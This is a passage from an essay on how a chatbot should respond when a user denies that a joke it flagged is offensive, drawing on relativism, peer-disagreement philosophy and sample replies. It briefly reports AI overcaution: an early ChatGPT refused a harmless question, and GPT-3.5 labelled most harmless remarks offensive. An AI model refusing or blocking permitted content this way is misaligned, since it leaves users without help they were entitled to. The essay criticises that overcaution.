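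*The Way Things Go* replies to a similar charge, that moral relativists must believe "anything goes". In one example, Alice says female genital mutilation is wrong and Beth says it isn't. Under MacFarlane's form of relativism, Alice normally judges Beth's claim by her own standard, so she can call it false. Recognising that the claim is true by Beth's standard may make Alice more patient, but she doesn't have to agree or keep quiet.

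*The Way Things Go* then argues that contextualists are the ones who end up silent. On their theory, Alice and Beth have both said something true, so Alice supposedly has to suspend judgement about the practice. This seems too strong, because a contextualist Alice can still call the practice wrong and, on her own theory, speak truly. She only has to stop saying that Beth's claim was false.

The same paper says that people who believe in one objective standard must either think themselves infallible or suspend judgement until they are certain. But people answer arithmetic questions all the time without believing that they never make mistakes.

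So a model can stand by its "yes" under any of these theories. Under relativism, it could even tell the user that his denial is false, as long as the standard relevant in the model's own context isn't the user's.

Relativism also gives a model no reason to say that all views of the joke are equally valid. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, points out that it is unclear from what perspective anyone could say this about moral systems. Ranking them all as equal would seem to require the kind of absolute standard that relativists deny exists, so a chatbot that calls every opinion equally valid is making a stronger claim than it may sound.

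### Following the custom of the setting

A man giving a speech on Friday mostly needs to know how his audience will take his joke, and an answer that judges the joke by its setting tells him that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) argue in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* that the norms of good conversation depend on what people are trying to achieve by talking, which is a more general reason to judge by the setting.

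Scientists want knowledge, so they should not present opinions as facts. A journal article needs citations for most of its claims, but two scientists discussing what to study next can share hunches. Citizens debating politics have to cooperate despite their different beliefs, so civility matters more. Storytellers want to be original, which often means breaking rules. A private story written with a chatbot need not be civil, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would still keep racist content out of many stories.

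A joke that would be fine at a comedy night can spoil a retirement party, where people go to thank someone in front of colleagues who will be working together again on Monday.

One difficulty is that settings are often unclear. A retirement speech is part ceremony and part comedy. The guests may include the colleague's grandchildren, and someone may post a video of the speech. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that many conversations mix purposes. Political satire, for instance, may deliberately break the norms of civil debate to expose hypocrisy. They also worry that people will use creative writing as a pretext to get around a model's norms. A user could similarly get a "no" by calling the party a roast.

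The model can deal with much of this by stating its assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that chatbots could make conversations better by spelling out the relevant context, even when the user hasn't thought about it. For example, the model might say, "I'm assuming that her family will be there and that your office doesn't usually do roasts." The user can then correct it. If he lies about the party, the person he misleads is mainly himself, because his audience on Friday will be the real one. (A forum moderator who misdescribes a forum to get a post removed is another matter.)

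Bad customs are a harder problem. Suppose the office has jeered at its older staff for years, and everyone under fifty thinks it's funny. The coal joke is mild by the office's standard, so a context-fixed answer would be "no". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see the same danger in rules of civility. In a caste-based society, "civil" speech may require some people to humble themselves before others, which doesn't show respect for everyone. They recommend following the conventions that are closely related to respect, tolerance and consideration, which are the point of civility.

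This seems right, but it means the answer no longer depends on context alone. Something other than local custom has to determine which local customs count, so at least a small part of the model's standard must apply everywhere.

Kempt and colleagues distinguish social appropriateness, which depends on the culture and the relationship between the people involved, from moral appropriateness, which covers what we would ask of every speaker. An office can decide for itself how much teasing is normal, but it can't make contempt for older people acceptable.

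Kempt and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since they first say that moral norms don't vary with context and later say that context affects moral appropriateness too. Perhaps the norms stay the same and context changes only what violates them.

The model could also state the custom and its own advice separately: "Most people there won't mind. I would still cut it, because she is the one who has had to laugh along." The user then learns what the custom is and why he might not want to follow it.

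### One standard for every user

If the model judges every joke by the same standard, the user and the colleague can compare chats without finding that it told each of them what they wanted to hear. Users also can't get a verdict they like better by claiming to have a different standard.

A single standard also protects people whose colleagues would outvote them. The only older woman in a young office can't count on its customs to protect her, and she may never learn what the others say when she is out of the room. Kempt and colleagues argue that stereotyping a group is wrong even if nobody in it ever finds out. A standard that depended on complaints would miss such cases.

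Kempt and colleagues think that the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback gives them corporate America's standards of politeness, which don't suit everyone. In parts of the United States, "How are you?" is just a greeting, whereas Germans tend to ask only if they want to know, so an American who doesn't wait for an answer may seem rude in Berlin.

A model used by a billion people could also change the customs it judges. Kempt and colleagues call this "corporate mainstreaming" and want companies to publish their norms and open them to public debate. The rules companies have since published still don't set a threshold for jokes.

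A company could instead limit the single standard to rules that nearly everyone can accept. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, even rival theories of democracy share the norm that people should not insult or threaten each other or deliberately wreck public debate. The theories differ in how much more civility they require.

A minimum like this is easier to justify to users around the world, but it doesn't settle whether the retirement joke's line about a coal-fired computer is an insult. The model needs a threshold to decide that, and people in different offices will disagree about where to put it.

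Making the standard strict enough to cover every doubtful case creates a different problem for a company, which Kempt and colleagues call "milquetoasting", after a timid cartoon character. An early version of ChatGPT refused to say what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have. Current models are much less clumsy, but a rule against all jokes about age would be a similar mistake, because it would forbid the joke that the colleague wrote about herself.

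### Reporting who would object

An attributed answer spares the model from choosing a standard, and the user can accept it without sharing anyone's values.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to prepare training data for a proposed AI system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true. The system would have no goals of its own, and its training would not reward it for answers that users like. Much of its training text would contain claims that people dispute, such as "Red is the best colour." Bengio and colleagues would convert these into records of who said what. Philosophers disagree about whether "Torture is wrong" can be true or false, but they can all agree that whether someone said it is a matter of fact.

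Bengio and colleagues are discussing training data, so applying their idea to a chatbot's replies extends it. Given a report that someone asserted a claim, their system would also have to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, since its truth is one possible explanation for the assertion. They don't promise that the system would discover the truth about morality. Similarly, if ten guests who don't know each other say that a joke is offensive, one possible explanation is that the joke is offensive.

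A chatbot that only reports other people's views can also be evasive. Suppose a user asks whether a joke comparing refugees to vermin is offensive. "Many people would find it offensive" is accurate, but it makes the joke's contempt sound like a matter of taste. Kempt and colleagues criticise chatbots that give "safe" answers by avoiding the question, and argue that we owe each other more than harmless replies.

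Reports of who would object aren't always neutral. A model has to choose whom to mention, and "activists would object" sounds very different from "her sister would object". Some users will also read a neutral report as approval.

A model still has some reason to keep its opinion to itself. Kempt and colleagues say that a chatbot should have a clearly defined role in a conversation, which they distinguish from taking sides on particular issues. That is hard to reconcile with their demand that it object to racism, unless the demand covers only fairly clear wrongs. A report alone isn't enough for the joke about refugees, but it may be all the user needs for the coal joke, and the model can give its own view if he asks.

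### How much evidence is "It isn't"?

The model may have misapplied whichever standard it uses. The user's disagreement could be evidence of that, and philosophers have studied how much weight such evidence should get.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by David Christensen, in which two friends at a restaurant each work out their share of the bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They are equally good at sums, and neither is drunk or tired. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. This is a *conciliatory* view. People with *steadfast* views think it can be reasonable to stick to your answer even when someone equally reliable disagrees.

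On the best-known conciliatory view, you also need a reason independent of the disagreement to dismiss your friend's answer, such as her having had too much wine.

The user differs somewhat from the friend at the restaurant. He knows the colleague and the model doesn't, so he can better predict how she will take the joke. But he also wrote the joke, and people tend to defend their own jokes, which is a separate reason to give his opinion less weight.

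A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model is 70 percent confident that the joke will hurt the colleague. If the user were its equal and put the chance at 30 percent, splitting the difference would take them both to 50 percent. But suppose that 90 percent of users would defend a joke that was going to hurt someone, and 95 percent would defend one that wasn't. When the user says "It isn't", the model's confidence should then become

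(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.69.

It has hardly changed, because he would probably have said that anyway. If he had found the joke in a book and worked with her for twenty years, his opinion would deserve much more weight.

A user who repeats the same judgment three times shouldn't change the AI's verdict much. The Encyclopedia compares people who disagree to two equally reliable thermometers, one showing 72 degrees and the other 75. Reading the second thermometer again gives you little more information about the room's temperature.

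Some philosophers defend steadfast views by pointing out that people often have evidence they can't fully share. The user may have such evidence from years of seeing what makes the colleague laugh. But he could put some of it into words, so the model has good reason to ask him about it before repeating its verdict.

All this assumes that one of them has made a mistake. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) defends the conciliatory view with a case in which two copy-editors count 76 and 70 errors in the same article. Their magazine has a strict style guide, so at least one of them must be wrong. Justin argues that the view applies only where disagreement is a sign of error, as it is here.

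If you like liquorice and I don't, our difference in taste gives neither of us a reason to reconsider. Sodoma thinks that moral disagreements do give people a reason to reconsider, and counts this against relativists who treat those disagreements as faultless. Sodoma suggests instead that people from different communities are often negotiating over which standard to use. If so, the disagreement may be a reason to ask whether your standard is a good one, even if you have applied it correctly.

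If the user and the model have each correctly applied different standards, the user's denial that the content is offensive is no evidence that the model made a mistake. This undercuts the common argument that a model should back down because offensiveness is subjective. A disagreement about a matter of fact, such as whether the guests will laugh, gives more reason to suspect a mistake.

Conciliatory views also have trouble with some moral disagreements. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, find it natural to think that a reasonable person would not lose much confidence in many contested moral judgements just because others disagree. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) argues that conciliatory views can't satisfactorily explain why. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, replies that this kind of worry relies on a very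 idealised picture of two equals, because in ethics we often don't know what the other person counts as evidence. A chatbot seldom knows this about a user unless the user says so.

### Three ways to answer the user

For the retirement joke, the best standard seems to be what is acceptable at the party, because the user has to speak there and the colleague has to sit and listen. But the model shouldn't excuse contempt just because it is customary there. The sample replies below use this standard and state it explicitly.

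**"It isn't. She wrote that joke herself and asked me to use it."** This reply should change the verdict. The joke's wording is the same, but the model was wrong about who wrote it.

In *COBRA Frames*, Zhou and colleagues show how much such facts can matter. They took 1,000 remarks from a website where people report everyday slights and had GPT-3.5 write one harmless and one offensive context for each, which it did for 982. Human raters then judged the remarks in both contexts. They found "That's a good girl" harmless when a parent was praising a daughter, and offensive when a male boss said it to a female employee. Workplaces accounted for about 28 percent of the contexts that made remarks more offensive and 6 percent of those that made them less so. For families, the figures were 3 and 11 percent. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the contexts, the percentages partly reflect how it tends to portray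 offices and families.

A single rule, such as "Don't talk down to adults", could explain the verdicts on both the parent and the boss. But a model needs information about who is speaking to whom, whichever kind of answer it gives.

It also has to use what it knows. On the cases where all the raters agreed, GPT-3.5 called nearly nine in ten of the harmless remarks offensive, despite having the context in front of it. That model is long out of date, but the same mistake here would mean thanking the user for the information and repeating the old verdict. A better reply would be:

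> "That changes my answer. I'd assumed the joke was yours. If she wrote it and wants it in, it isn't offensive at this party. The guests won't know it's hers, though, so you could start with 'She made me promise to read this one out.'"

The model can't check his story. It could ask for proof, but that would insult him if the story were true, and if it were false, the colleague would find out on Friday anyway.

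If the user replies, "It isn't. Jokes about age are never offensive," the model should keep the same verdict for the party, because the reply adds no information about the colleague or the guests. The model can still address the user's rule and explain what is wrong with it.

> "I don't think that's true of all of them. If people have been hinting for years that she's past it, one more joke can hurt. This joke is fine by your rule, but she and the guests may not share your rule, and I'd still call it offensive for this party. It's your speech, so it's up to you. If you want a laugh about how long she's been there, you could make fun of the computer: 'Her first computer filled a whole room. She has outlasted it, and the six that came after it.'"

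The user might answer that his office really does accept jokes about age, and that the colleague teases others just as much. That would be new information about the party, so the model should reconsider rather than hold him to the general rule just because he began with it.

When a user replies **"It isn't,"** the model should check its reasoning once for anything it missed and ask for the fact most likely to change its verdict.

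> "I may be missing something. Does she know about the joke, or do people there often tease each other like this? If not, I'd still leave it out, because it turns a speech about her work into one about her age."

If the user only repeats the same point, asking again will start to feel like an interrogation. The model can drop the matter without pretending to agree.

> "I still see it differently, but we don't have to agree about it. Shall we work on the ending?"

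Some users will find this stubborn. The user can still use the joke, whatever the model says. If he later wonders whether to cut it, he will know that the model didn't say "no" just to end the argument.

### When the user belongs to the group

Suppose a gay man writes an invitation to a birthday weekend that greets his friends with an anti-gay slur they all use for each other. He asks a model whether the invitation is offensive. The model answers yes, and he replies, "It isn't. I'm gay, and so is everyone on the list."

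A standard that counted every slur as offensive would work badly for slurs used within a group. Kempt and colleagues point out that members of some subcultures greet each other with slurs that sound highly offensive to outsiders. If a gay man asked about a slur he uses with other gay men, a model that went by outsiders' reactions would impose their judgment on how gay men talk to each other. Answering that some people find the word offensive would not be much better, since he already knows that.

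In his reply, he tells the model who is speaking and who is listening, which can change what the word conveys. His reply also suggests that he has heard the word from people who meant it as an insult, so he is probably better placed than the model to judge when it hurts.

He can't speak for every gay man, though. Perhaps one friend on the list is seventy, and strangers shouted that word at him while they beat him up. He has never mentioned it, because the others enjoy the joke. The user's standard and the custom of the group both count the greeting as harmless, and it may still spoil this man's weekend. The model can't know about him, but it can leave room for him:

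> "Thanks, I hadn't realised who was on the list. Among friends who all use the word for each other, I wouldn't call it offensive. If you think anyone has bad memories of it, you could greet him differently."

Someone could lie about being gay to get this answer, but he would gain very little, because it only describes a group of friends he doesn't have.

People can say harmful things about groups they belong to. If the man writing the retirement speech were 66 himself, the coal joke might sound friendly. But a line calling everyone over sixty dead weight would still be contemptuous, and younger managers might gladly quote it.

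The audience also matters. If the man with the birthday printed the same greeting on posters for a street party, his friends would understand it, but passers-by would not know who wrote it or for whom.
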